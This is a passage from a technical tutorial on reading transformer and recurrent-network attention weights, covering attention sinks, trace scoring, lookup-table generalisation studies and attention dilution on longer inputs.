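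Squared distance gives three clearly different values here, but different kinds of attention can produce the same value. A longer trace that is perfectly sharp but points to the wrong position at 29% of its steps would also score 0.58. No single score identifies all three kinds of attention in general, but target mass and entropy together identify them in this example. High mass means systematic attention, low mass with high entropy means diffuse attention, and low mass with low entropy means sharp attention to the wrong place.

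For sharp errors, the average weight at each distance from the target shows what kind of mistake the model makes. A peak one position to the right suggests attention runs ahead, while equal peaks on both sides suggest it swaps neighbours, as in trace C.

### Attention sinks

Many transformer heads put most of their weight on a position that has nothing to do with the task, usually the first token. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads, and the first is often a special start marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, went to the start marker. They also measured the sink rate, which is the share of all heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and the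 first token as position 0, it is:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i,0} > \epsilon\right]$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.8, the rate was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a position that gets a large weight but contributes little, so high weight alone doesn't make a position a sink. It lists the first token as a common sink, along with separators, punctuation and other tokens with little meaning.

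The simplest explanation is that softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is necessary for a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger symbol and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger step, it could output zero only by shrinking those tokens' contributions to almost nothing, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. So as its error approaches zero, the model must put nearly all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger step. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only at some non-trigger step in at least one layer. A model can solve the task without a sink if softmax is replaced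 with a function whose weights need not sum to 1.

Barbero and colleagues propose a complementary reason for sinks. Repeated attention mixes the positions' vectors until they become too similar, and a head that attends to the start token adds little to this mixing. When they trained small language models on different context lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common with longer contexts. But Ran-Milo's small models developed strong sinks on short sequences, so short training inputs don't always prevent them.

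Sun and colleagues found that architecture also affects sink behaviour. In language models that they trained from scratch, increasing the size of each head from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%. Adding a gate that let each head reduce its output depending on the current input removed most of the sink behaviour with little loss in prediction quality. This fits Ran-Milo's result, since a gate gives the head another way to contribute nothing.

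Researchers disagree about whether sinks do nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks actively suppress information, because the vector at a sink points against those of the other tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing interpretations in the literature, one that a sink is a null position and the other that it is a staging area where the model stores information to retrieve later. A researcher should therefore report a sink separately rather than delete it.

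### Reporting scores with and without the sink

A sink can make good attention look bad. Add a start token to each row of traces A and B, give it a weight of 0.80, and scale the other weights down to a total of 0.20. Trace A's target mass falls from 0.93 to 0.19 and its largest-weight accuracy from 3/3 to 0/3, although the head still chooses among the task symbols exactly as before. Trace B also scores 0/3. For a row with weight $s$ on the sink, the entropy is:

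$$H = h(s) + (1-s)H'$$

Here $h(s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and all other positions, and $H'$ is the entropy among those other positions. Adding the sink brings A to 0.81 bits and B to 1.04, which reduces the difference between them from 1.14 bits to 0.23. A systematic head and a diffuse one now have similar entropies, both low for four positions.

The remedy is to report the sink's weight $s_i$ at each step and compute the other scores on renormalised weights:

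$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-s_i}$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses the same decomposition, treating $1-s_i$ as a gate that controls how active the head is. Researchers have to report the gate beside the renormalised scores because, if the sink takes 0.99 of a row's attention, renormalising magnifies the remaining 1% a hundredfold, and a perfect diagonal in it may have no effect on the output. They can set a minimum for $1-s_i$ in advance and report how many rows fall below it. They can also discount a sink by multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it selects.

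Su and colleagues describe a common test for finding the sink, which adds up the weight each token receives over all rows and flags tokens with more than $\tau$ times the average. One study sets $\tau$ to 1,000. In a square self-attention grid over $n$ tokens, no token can receive more than $n$ times the average, so this threshold can't flag anything in a sequence of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Small tasks such as a lookup-table problem need a much lower threshold.

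The sink may also fall on a target. In "001 t2 t1" without a start token, a large weight on 001 is correct at step 1 and may be a sink at steps 2 and 3, so removing that column would delete a real target. Including a start token from the beginning of training makes sinks and targets easier to tell apart, but adding or removing the token later changes the model's behaviour. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from a model that had always seen it in first position, the sink disappeared and the validation loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

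Some newer models include a learned sink in the softmax calculation, so the recorded weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Checking for other sinks is still necessary. When *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink, the first token remained the main sink in several heads.

### Combining inputs and training runs

Scores should normally be computed for each trace and then averaged. Averaging the grids first works only if every input has the same target pattern, since otherwise sharp traces with different targets blend into a diffuse one. Ran-Milo's maps avoid this problem because the trigger is at position 8 in all 1,000 test inputs. A second map gives the standard deviation of each weight, which distinguishes a steady weight of 0.5 from one that averages 0.5 by alternating between 0 and 1.

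A single heatmap can mislead because scores can vary widely between inputs. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, the last layer's raw attention had a mean correlation of 0.29 with word importance, and the standard deviation across 2,000 sentences was 0.39. A researcher could easily have found one sentence where attention closely matched importance and another where the correlation was negative. Reporting the distribution of scores, separately for each kind and length of input, keeps readers from judging the whole set by one sentence.

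A researcher with several training runs should score each one and report how the scores vary. If the runs fall into distinct groups, the overall mean may not describe any of them. Gatmiry and colleagues found two kinds of solution among their sorting models and averaged some of their attention measurements over the 23 runs of one kind. Such differences need not affect accuracy. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on nested brackets and found that their attention maps were very different, although all the models were at least 97% accurate. They warn that claims based on single heads can mislead.

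Searching through many heads for a good match also risks finding one by chance. If each row of a three-position trace pointed to a random position, a head would match the full diagonal with probability 1/27. Among the 48 heads of the original transformer's encoder, the chance of at least one match would be about 84% if the heads were independent. Among the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 38 would match. Random matches are rare on longer inputs, but a head whose attention always moves one position to the right with each row still matches every diagonal.

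A researcher who has to search for a head can choose it on one set of inputs, score it on another, and report how many heads they searched. They need to run the same search on an untrained baseline. The scoring inputs should include some that require a different order, such as the reversed lookup problems, to expose heads that follow a fixed positional pattern. The researcher also has to repeat the search for each training run, because head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

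## Worked example: systematic and diffuse attention in lookup-table models

The habit of reading sharp, well-placed attention as a sign of a systematic solution developed in studies of lookup-table models in 2018 and 2019. Hupkes and colleagues set the pattern when they trained recurrent encoder-decoders with and without supervision of their attention, found a large gap in accuracy on held-out problems, and printed attention plots that seemed to explain it. The models are small and old by current standards, but the case is still worth studying because later experiments tested separate parts of the explanation.

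### Guiding attention during training

Hupkes and colleagues suspected that ordinary training gives a network too little information about which parts of an input are reusable. They compare it to a visitor who memorises the way from hotel to conference to restaurant as a single route, and who is then lost when coming to the conference from a gym. Attentive guidance supplies the missing information through its extra loss. With $\alpha_{ij}$ for the model's weights as before, and $a_{ij}$ equal to 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the loss is:

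$$\mathcal{L}_{AG} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

Only the target position $t_i$ contributes at each step, so the loss is the average of $-\log\alpha_{i,t_i}$. It is zero when all the weight falls on the targets. For the three invented traces in the previous section, the loss is 0.07 for the systematic trace, 0.98 for the diffuse one and 2.09 for the sharp one with the tables in the wrong order. Target mass barely separated the last two, but the loss does, because the logarithm heavily penalises a near-zero weight on the target. Guidance therefore penalises confident mistakes more than diffuse attention.

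The training procedure adds this loss to the usual loss for wrong outputs, each with its own weighting factor. Korrel, who worked on the same project, weighted the two equally and also found that guiding the model on only a small part of the training set helped a great deal. Guidance is used only during training, so the model computes its own attention on test problems.

### The search and the eight runs

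A gap between two models means little if one was badly configured, so Hupkes and colleagues first ran a grid search. They tried four embedding sizes (16 to 128), five hidden-layer sizes (32 to 512), several ways of scoring positions, and attention placed before or after the decoder's recurrent step. They trained each configuration three times.

No unguided configuration averaged more than 30% on the held-out problems, though all were nearly perfect on the training data. Guided models needed a fairly large hidden layer to generalise well, but even the smallest beat the larger unguided ones. The unguided models' loss on held-out problems rose during training, a standard sign of overfitting, while the guided models' loss never did.

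The researchers then trained the best configuration of each kind eight times. The unguided models did poorly on every test set. The guided models were nearly perfect on new starting strings and did well on unseen compositions. They were weaker on compositions that included tables they had seen only on their own, where some runs fell short of a perfect score.

The two winning configurations had different embedding sizes, 128 for the unguided model and 16 for the guided one. Baan and colleagues removed that difference by training five models of each kind with embeddings of 16 and a hidden layer of 512. Their accuracies, averaged over the five runs with the range in brackets, were:

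| Test set | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 21% (20–23) | 100% |
| Held-out compositions | 22% (16–25) | 100% |
| Held-out tables | 5% (3–7) | 93% (85–98) |
| t7 combined with t8 | 2% (0–6) | 87% (69–97) |

The unguided column is some evidence against the usual view that these models only memorise. On an unseen composition, a model that stored each pair of tables as one label could only copy the starting string and guess the other two strings, so it would be right about once in 64 attempts, or 1.6% of the time. The unguided models scored 22%, about the same as on familiar compositions with new strings. They seem to have learned something about the single tables, though not enough to answer reliably.

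### Symbol rewriting

Symbol rewriting produces three outputs for each input symbol, so its target attention pattern is a staircase instead of a diagonal. Many outputs are correct for any one input, which makes answers hard to memorise. Hupkes and colleagues trained each configuration 50 times because earlier work had found large differences between runs.

Guided models were more accurate across the test sets, varied less from run to run and converged sooner, but they didn't fully solve the task. Korrel reports that they were almost perfect on inputs of the trained lengths but only slightly better than the unguided models on shorter and longer ones. Both kinds of model overfitted this time, so guidance doesn't always produce the smooth loss curves seen in the lookup task.

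The best guided model had 256 hidden units and the best unguided one had only 64, but an unguided model with the guided model's dimensions did about as badly as the 64-unit one. A lesser worry is that the researchers chose both kinds of model using a validation set that included repeated symbols and some unfamiliar lengths, so the choice used some information about the test conditions.

### Reading the published plots

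Hupkes and colleagues print one lookup-table plot for each kind of model. In the guided model's plot, the attention weight moves from the starting string to the first table and then to the second. In the unguided model's plot, the weight is already spread out in the first row, where the correct position is easiest to identify, and it shows no such movement afterward. The symbol-rewriting plots show a similar contrast. The guided model's attention stays on the input symbol being rewritten, and the unguided model's does not.

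Korrel describes the unguided lookup models somewhat differently, writing that the decoder often attended only to the encoder's final state, where the encoder had gathered all the relevant information. Such attention is sharp, so on a three-position input, a model that always reads the last position has an entropy of zero, compared with 1.58 bits for flat attention, although both have a target mass of 1/3. Its attention is also easier to interpret than a flat trace, because a decoder that reads a summary of the whole input at every step is probably not using attention to pick out tables. "Diffuse" covers both behaviours in these papers, and only scores over many inputs would show how common each was.

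The two plots show different kinds of held-out input, which weakens the comparison, but a larger weakness is that the guided model's training rewarded it for producing this pattern. A neat diagonal on a new problem therefore shows little more than that the model still moves its attention one place to the right.

The accuracies are harder to dismiss, because guidance indicates which table to read but not what the table contains or how to apply it to a string the model has just computed. The guided models in Baan and colleagues' study were trained to apply t7 and t8 only to starting strings, yet they applied them correctly within compositions 93% of the time. Something about the training had pushed them towards separate, reusable tables. But the extra loss changes the encoder and decoder as well as the attention weights, so the accuracies alone can't establish that better attention was responsible.

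### Forcing attention to be sharp

Hupkes and colleagues did not find improvements similar to those from guidance when they made attention sharp without guiding it. Sharpness alone might have explained why guidance works, since a decoder that receives one clear vector at a time might learn the tables separately, whatever the order. To test this, they trained unguided models with Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the log of each weight and rescales the result so that nearly all the weight lands on one position.

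In a comparable test in Korrel's thesis, adding Gumbel softmax to a standard model changed its accuracy from 31% to 34% on held-out inputs and from 9% to 8% on held-out tables, and left it at 39% on held-out compositions. The standard deviations were as high as 12 points, so these differences are noise.

This rules out sharpness alone as the cause of the guided models' success. A model forced to attend to one position can still attend to the wrong one. A later experiment with seq2attn suggests that sharpness might help once something else directs attention to the right position.

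### Longer chains and oracle guidance

When Hupkes and colleagues gave the guided models longer chains of tables, attention became more diffuse and accuracy fell quickly. Korrel found that accuracy dropped dramatically with a single extra table, and that the models often wrote the end marker too early. Training on chains of up to five tables did not solve the problem, so the guided models had not learned a rule that works at any length. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* hypothesizes that ordinary attention tracks position through a kind of counter in the encoder's states, and that this counter is unlikely to work beyond the trained lengths, which could explain the failure.

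But the decoder's state after three lookups is also unfamiliar, and this could have caused both the loss of focus and the fall in accuracy. To separate the two, Hupkes and colleagues used oracle guidance, which replaces the attention weights the model computes with the target pattern. Models with oracle guidance almost always reached perfect accuracy on both tasks, even on very long chains of tables.

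The oracle models had trained with the correct attention weights from the start, so they were different models from the ones that failed. Korrel took models trained with ordinary guidance and replaced their attention weights with the correct ones only at test time. They then handled longer chains about as well as the oracle models did. Because these were the same models whose attention had become diffuse, the result shows that their decoders could already apply a third or fourth table and that they lacked only the right attention.

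Some of the gain from the swap may come from preventing early stopping, which was a common error. The target pattern runs on to the full stop at the end of the input, so it also indicates when to write the end marker. The result also doesn't carry over to unguided models, whose decoders never learned to work with one table at a time. Giving them the correct weights might not help, and a failure would be ambiguous.

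Korrel tested attention guidance on SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions. On a test with longer outputs than in training, unguided models scored 8%, guided models 13% and oracle models 100%. The oracle's target for each action is the word that names it, so for "walk left twice" it points to "left", "walk", "left" and "walk" in turn. These targets nearly give the answer, since the decoder only has to translate word by word. Korrel concludes that guidance moved the difficulty of the task from producing the output to producing the attention.

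In another SCAN test, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, and the models were tested on longer commands that included it. Oracle models, whose attention was correct by construction, scored 0.06%, so a model can attend systematically and still almost completely fail to generalise. Korrel thinks the test may be flawed, since nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" behaves like "walk" or "run".

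### Looking for specialised neurons

If guided and unguided models have different solutions, the networks should differ internally as well as in their attention. Baan and colleagues looked for internal differences with diagnostic classifiers, which are linear models trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Theirs predicted which table the encoder had just read. They ranked the encoder's 512 units by their weight in the classifier, then added units one at a time until the classifier reached 95% of its full accuracy.

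The unguided models needed 35 units on average, and the guided models needed 2. A classifier with access to all units did about equally well for both (98% and 100%), so the unguided encoder also represented the current table, but spread the information across more units. The gap was much wider in the decoder. A classifier using the decoder's gates, which control how much new information each unit takes in, identified the current table perfectly in guided models but only about half the time in unguided ones. Always guessing the most common table would score 12.5%.

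The decoder result is less independent of the attention plots than it looks. A guided decoder's attention selects a vector for the current table at each step, while an unguided decoder receives a blend of vectors or a summary of the whole input. The current table should therefore be easier to detect in the guided decoder, even if the two decoders were otherwise alike. The two-unit group in the encoder is better evidence of a change beyond the attention weights.

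Baan and colleagues also moved components between guided and unguided models. They froze each transplanted component and retrained the rest of the receiving model, using guidance only if that model was a guided one. They tested the results on the hardest test set, t7 combined with t8, on which the intact guided models in this experiment averaged 82%.

| Model retrained | Frozen part from the other kind | Accuracy |
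|---|---|---|
| Guided | Whole encoder | 17% |
| Guided | Whole decoder | 12% |
| Guided | Encoder embeddings | 75% |
| Guided | Decoder embeddings | 31% |
| Guided | Decoder's recurrent weights | 91% |
| Unguided | Whole encoder | 2% |
| Unguided | Whole decoder | 2% |

A guided model given an unguided encoder or decoder could not recover, even though guidance continued throughout retraining. Rewarding the right attention pattern is therefore not enough when half of the network has already learned a different solution. An unguided model given a guided encoder or decoder did not improve, so neither guided half contains the systematic solution in a form that the other half learns to use through ordinary training.

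In a last experiment, Baan and colleagues kept only the 5% of neurons with the largest weights, about 26 in the encoder and 26 in the decoder. Accuracy on the hardest set fell to 12%, then rose to 93% after 20 more epochs of training, above the full network's 82%. They concluded that most neurons don't contribute to the compositional solution. The drop to 12% is evidence against a strong version of that claim, since the pruned network could hardly do the task before retraining. The experiment does show that a very small network can represent the solution. Retraining a random 5% of neurons in the same way would show whether the strongly connected ones were special.

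### Finding the pattern without attention labels

Attentive guidance requires someone to label the training data with the correct attention, which Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge is a strong limitation. Korrel and colleagues built seq2attn to get similar behaviour without those labels. Besides the restricted decoder described earlier, it has a transcoder, which uses the encoder's states to select an input symbol for the decoder. During training, Gumbel softmax makes each selection all-or-nothing. At test time, the transcoder takes the position with the highest score. The decoder also multiplies its own state by the vector it receives, which the researchers call full focus. This makes the vector hard to ignore.

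Over ten runs, seq2attn scored 100% on held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables. Standard models averaged 38%, 43% and 8%, respectively. The printed attention trace for seq2attn follows the target pattern on a held-out problem.

This trace is better evidence than the guided model's because training did not specify where the weight should go. The model learned to put it on the diagonal because doing so helped with the task. The trace's sharpness is not evidence of learning, since the architecture guarantees zero entropy even in an untrained copy.

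Korrel's thesis reports what each component contributed. The figures are average accuracies for a standard model with some of the components added:

| Components added | Held-out inputs | Held-out compositions | Held-out tables | t7 with t8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 39% | 9% | 0% |
| Attention delivers single-symbol vectors | 83% | 85% | 31% | 17% |
| Full focus | 86% | 92% | 30% | 0% |
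| Single-symbol vectors and transcoder | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| All except Gumbel softmax | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing what attention passes to the decoder, or making the decoder use it, helped far more than making attention sharp. The row without Gumbel softmax has a standard deviation of 47 points in every column, which is what three runs scoring 100%, 100% and 0% would produce. If those were the scores, the model can find the full solution without forced sharpness, and Gumbel softmax helps it do so more reliably, though three runs are too few to be confident of this.

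Korrel and colleagues also tested for systematic behaviour without using attention. They changed the correct answers for three of the eight starting strings in the composition t1 t2, so that a model could learn those three only by memorising them, and tracked how often models gave the original, rule-based answers during training. Between the fifth and fifteenth epochs, seq2attn models gave as many as eight rule-based answers out of eight, so they were applying the rule to the exceptions too. The number later dropped to five as they memorised the exceptions. The standard models learned the exceptions without going through such a phase. These behavioural results agree with the attention evidence.

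The traces also helped explain errors. In one SCAN test, the models had to carry out "jump around right" after seeing "around" only with "left" in training. Seq2attn scored 36%, against 0.3% for a standard model. When it failed, Seq2attn turned left whenever it attended to "around" and turned right when it attended to "right". The researchers inferred that the model treated "around" and "left" as interchangeable. Korrel found no clear sign of this similarity in the model's embeddings of the two words, so the evidence for where the model went wrong is stronger than the evidence for why.

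Two other results from the thesis qualify this success. On chains of three tables, seq2attn averaged 0.55% and stopped early even more often than the standard models, so its perfect results and attention traces on every two-table test did not predict how it would do on three. In symbol rewriting, seq2attn often departed from the staircase while still giving correct outputs. Korrel points out that only the first of each three outputs needs attention on the right symbol, because the decoder can remember it for the next two. The target pattern was therefore stricter than the task required, and scoring these traces by target mass would have penalized the model for a harmless difference.

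### What happened with transformers

A recurrent encoder reads "001 t2 t1" in the order in which the tables apply, which makes the task easier. Transformers have no such built-in order. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained transformer encoders on chains of one to five tables and tested them on chains of nine and ten, using both the usual order and the reverse. The models had to output only the final string, not the intermediate ones.

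A systematic trace looks different without intermediate outputs, because the model has to apply the tables inside the network, one layer after another. The record is a stack of grids, one per layer. Ideally, each position applies its own table once its neighbour's result is available, then passes the new result to the next position. The last position then reads the answer.

| Model | Longer chains, usual order | Longer chains, reverse order |
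|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 13% | 12% |
| With relative positions | 23% | 13% |
| With relative positions and copy gate | 99% | 19% |
| With a choice of absolute or relative positions, and copy gate | 98% | 98% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% |

With eight possible answers, guessing would score 12.5%. All five models were perfect on chains of the trained lengths, except that the standard transformer averaged 82% in reverse order. In the printed attention maps for the transformer with relative positions (where attention depends on the distance between two positions), the pattern becomes blurry after a few layers. Csordás and colleagues present this alongside the model's failure on longer chains, much as Hupkes and colleagues had done with their unguided models.

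The Neural Data Router introduces a copy gate, which lets a position pass through a layer unchanged, and geometric attention, which favours the nearest match. Geometric attention gives each position $j$ a probability $P_{ij}$ of matching position $i$'s query, then multiplies $P_{ij}$ by the probability that no closer position matches.

$$A_{ij} = P_{ij}\prod_{k \text{ closer than } j}(1-P_{ik})$$

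If the two nearest candidates each match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the other gets 0.09. These weights need not sum to 1, unlike softmax weights, so a practitioner has to record the row total before computing an entropy.

On a chain of ten tables, the router's attention moved along the sequence as expected, with the last sharp read in the tenth step. Before a position's input was ready, its attention was diffuse, but this was harmless because its gate stayed closed and kept the result from changing anything. A score averaged over all layers would count this diffuse attention as a fault, so the target pattern for such a model has to specify the layer in which each position should focus.

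The study's most convincing use of attention is to explain why the model with relative positions and a copy gate did almost perfectly in the usual order and badly in reverse. Csordás and colleagues found from its attention maps that the last position located the answer by distance rather than content. This worked in the usual order, where the final table is always next to the end, but not in reverse order, where the table is near the beginning and the distance to it grows with the chain. They therefore let the model choose between relative and absolute positions, and accuracy in reverse order rose from 19% to 98%.

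Another of their experiments fits the same diagnosis. When they took the answer from the first position instead of the last, the gated model's results swapped, with 17% in the usual order and 100% in reverse. A model that finds its answer at a fixed distance should behave this way. The attention maps had suggested this specific fault, and changes to the model supported that.

The blurry maps are harder to interpret because they may reflect a lack of depth or training as much as the absence of a rule. The ungated transformers had 11 layers and the router had 14, and depth matters in this task. A router with 10 layers scored 75% and 62% on the longer chains, and one with 8 layers scored under 25%, with no loss on the trained lengths. Csordás and colleagues could not get ungated transformers of comparable size to perform well even on the trained lengths, but they could train a 14-layer version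 after adding adaptive computation time, which lets a model vary how many layers it uses. With relative positions and twice as many training steps, this version reached 99% on longer chains in the usual order but stayed at 13% in reverse. An ungated transformer can therefore learn to extend the chain in one direction.

The contrast was also less clear on ListOps, a task in which a model evaluates nested operations such as the maximum or median of a list. The router scored 99% on expressions nested more deeply than in training, and some of its heads linked each operation to its arguments. The transformer with relative positions scored 79%. Csordás and colleagues found parts of the same attention patterns in it, at least in the examples they inspected, and thought this explained its fairly high accuracy.

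## Longer inputs: telling diluted attention from attention to the wrong place

On chains longer than those in training, Hupkes and colleagues' guided models lost both their focus and their accuracy, and supplying the correct weights restored most of the accuracy. This suggests that the problem was in the attention, but doesn't show how the scores behind the weights had changed. The right position may still have had the highest score while a growing number of competitors took most of the weight, or the highest score may have moved to a wrong position. Both changes lower target mass and can make a heatmap look blurred. They need different treatment because sharpening the attention helps in the first case but puts even more weight on the wrong position in the second.

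### How a target loses weight while keeping the highest score

Suppose the target's score exceeds the score of each of the other $n-1$ positions by a margin $m$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the target's exponential gives its weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-m}}$$

Solving for the margin gives $m = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. To hold the weight steady, the margin therefore has to grow like $\log n$.

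| Positions | Target's weight when $m = 5$ | Entropy in bits (maximum) | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.80 (4) | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 6.00 (8) | 7.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 9.28 (10) | 9.1 |

With 1,024 positions, the row looks almost flat and its entropy is close to the maximum. But the target still has 148 times the weight of any other position, as it did with 16.

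The equal competitors only simplify the arithmetic. The general result comes from Veličković and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*. It assumes a fixed softmax temperature (a number that divides the scores before the exponential) and scores that stay within a range of fixed width $\Delta$, however long the input. Every weight in the row then lies between two bounds:

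$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{\Delta}} \;\le\; \alpha_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so no position can keep a substantial weight as $n$ grows, an effect called dispersion. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) derives the range of scores from the model itself. If the vectors entering the attention layer have length at most 1, every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector, so the width $\Delta$ is $2\sigma$.

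The theorem doesn't establish when dilution becomes serious. A margin of 20 would keep the target's weight above 0.99 up to nearly 5 million positions. In practice, dilution depends on the margin the model learned in training, and short inputs require only a small one. With 16 positions, a margin of 5 is enough for a weight of 0.91, and widening it further would barely reduce the training loss. The assumption of a fixed range can also fail. Some models add a term to the score that grows with position or distance. This lets the margin grow with length, but it can also move the highest score away from the target.

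Diluted weights don't always spoil the output. Suppose the target's weight falls to 0.13 and the vectors at all other positions contribute nothing. The head then outputs the right vector at 13% of its size, and a later normalisation step can restore its size. If the other vectors instead have a substantial average, they outweigh the target. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their task, where a head that filters out the irrelevant symbols is diluted only by the relevant ones, however long the input.

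### Errors on flip-flop strings

In the flip-flop task, a string such as "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" alternates instructions with bits. After "w" (write) the bit goes into memory, after "i" (ignore) it doesn't matter, and after "r" (read) the model must produce the last bit written, so the target position is always known.

Liu and colleagues trained models on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were ignores, with writes and reads equally common among the rest. They then tested on sparse strings with 98% ignores and dense strings with 10%, using over 300,000 reads from each kind of string. Most of these test strings could occur in training, but only extremely rarely. They are also 512 symbols long, but they differ from the training strings in the distance back to the last write and the number of writes that compete with it. By calculation, a training string contains about 26 writes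 on average, a sparse one three or four, and a dense one about 115.

Their baseline transformer, with six layers of eight heads, made no errors on new strings like those in training, except in a few runs that had not converged. It made occasional errors on sparse and dense strings, and the error rate varied widely between random seeds and even between checkpoints of one run. A one-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was perfect in all 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training steps. The researchers prove that two layers with one head each can solve the task, so the transformers had enough capacity.

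Dilution could explain some of the errors on dense strings, where more than four times as many writes share the attention weight as in the training strings. It explains the errors on sparse strings poorly, because those contain fewer competing writes than the training strings and only slightly more ignores. A short memory can't explain all the results either. A model that used only the most recent symbols would do well on dense strings and guess on most sparse ones, but these models answered most sparse reads correctly.

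The researchers trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to remove the errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of 25 such runs made no detectable error. Larger models and more data of the original kind helped far less. Changing the softmax temperature did not remove the errors. Attention-sharpening losses, which reward low entropy or a large maximum weight during training, reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but no model reliably reached zero errors without the rare sparse and dense strings in its training data.

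To see what sharpening did, Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task, in which each symbol is a write of 0, a write of 1 or a blank. One head in one layer can solve it by attending to the latest write. Some sharpened models learned to do this, but others put nearly all their attention on a wrong write, often an early one. The researchers suggest that models tend to attend to early writes because these are visible from more rows during training.

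An entropy loss can't correct a head that attends sharply to the wrong write, because the loss is equally low whether the head puts a weight of 1 on the first write or the latest. Only the ordinary loss on the output penalises the mistake, and a sharp softmax passes back very little gradient to positions with almost no weight. Low-entropy attention therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a systematic solution, particularly when training rewarded low entropy directly.

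In a larger model, a head that looks perfect on one input doesn't show that the model will be right on others. In one sharpened six-layer transformer, a first-layer head matched the ideal pattern exactly on the printed example, yet sharpened models of this kind still made errors on the rare strings. High entropy is equally poor evidence of failure on this task, because a head that spreads its weight over all the writes of the correct bit also gives the right answer. The unsharpened models often had messy attention and correct outputs. Sharp attention can still help rule positions out. In a model with one layer and one head, a position with practically zero weight can't affect the output through that head.

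### How position can move the highest score

Liu and colleagues also explain how a head can attend to the right place at one length and confidently to the wrong place at a longer one. They consider a single head whose input vectors include the position number divided by a constant. The score that row $i$ gives to position $j$ then includes a term $c\,ij$, where $c$ comes from the learned weights. They prove that the head can work at every length only if $c$ is exactly zero.

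The proof uses two strings. The first has a write at position 1 and blanks everywhere else. In row $T$, the correct position is that write. The term adds $cT$ to its score and $cT^2$ to the score of the blank at position $T$, so if $c$ is positive, the blank scores higher once $T$ is large enough. The second string also has a write at position $T-1$, which is now the correct one. If $c$ is negative, the term lowers the later write's score by roughly $|c|T^2$ and the earlier write's by only $|c|T$, so the earlier write scores higher once $T$ is large enough.

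A small $c$ can go unnoticed during training. Suppose a write's content gives it a lead of 10 over a blank, $c$ is 0.00002, and position has no other effect. The write still leads the last blank by 5.0 at length 500, but trails it by 3.9 at length 834.

The researchers observed this kind of drift in a head trained on strings of 500 symbols, half of them writes. They gave it a string of 834 symbols with only two writes, the second at position 34. Early rows attended to the latest write, but the attention drifted over later rows until the last ones attended to recent blanks, which carried no information about the answer. No amount of sharpening would have returned the attention to the second write.

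The proof covers one way of encoding position. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, compare several, again for a single head, and assume that only position determines where it attends. They fit the head's positional scores to a target pattern at a short length $L_0$, recompute the scores on a longer grid of length $L$, and count the new rows on which the target still has the highest score:

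$$\alpha_L = \frac{\text{new rows on which the target alone scores highest}}{\text{new rows scored}}$$

This $\alpha_L$ is a fraction of rows, not an attention weight. The answer depends on how the target moves as the input grows. A relative encoding uses only distances, while a learned absolute encoding has a separate vector for each position. In the version below, all positions beyond the training length reuse the last trained vector.

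| What each row must read | Relative encoding | Learned absolute encoding |
|---|---|---|
| A position a fixed distance back | Extends to longer inputs | Fails, because all new positions tie |
| A fixed position, such as the first | Fails | Extends to longer inputs |
| A position whose distance grows with the input | Fails | Fails |

The relative column applies to heads whose score is highest at one particular distance. Such a head keeps attending at that distance, so it can't follow a target that moves further away. The entry for the previous position also depends on the encoding. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to distance, so its positional peak is always at the current position, and position alone can't make a head select the previous one.

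In the lookup-table task, a transformer that treats prompt and answer as one sequence must attend further back as the number of tables grows. In "001 t2 t1 001 000 011", the row that produces each output symbol must attend to the prompt symbol two places back. With nine tables, the distance is nine places. A head that found the tables only by distance would produce a perfect diagonal on two-table problems but attend to the wrong symbol on longer ones.

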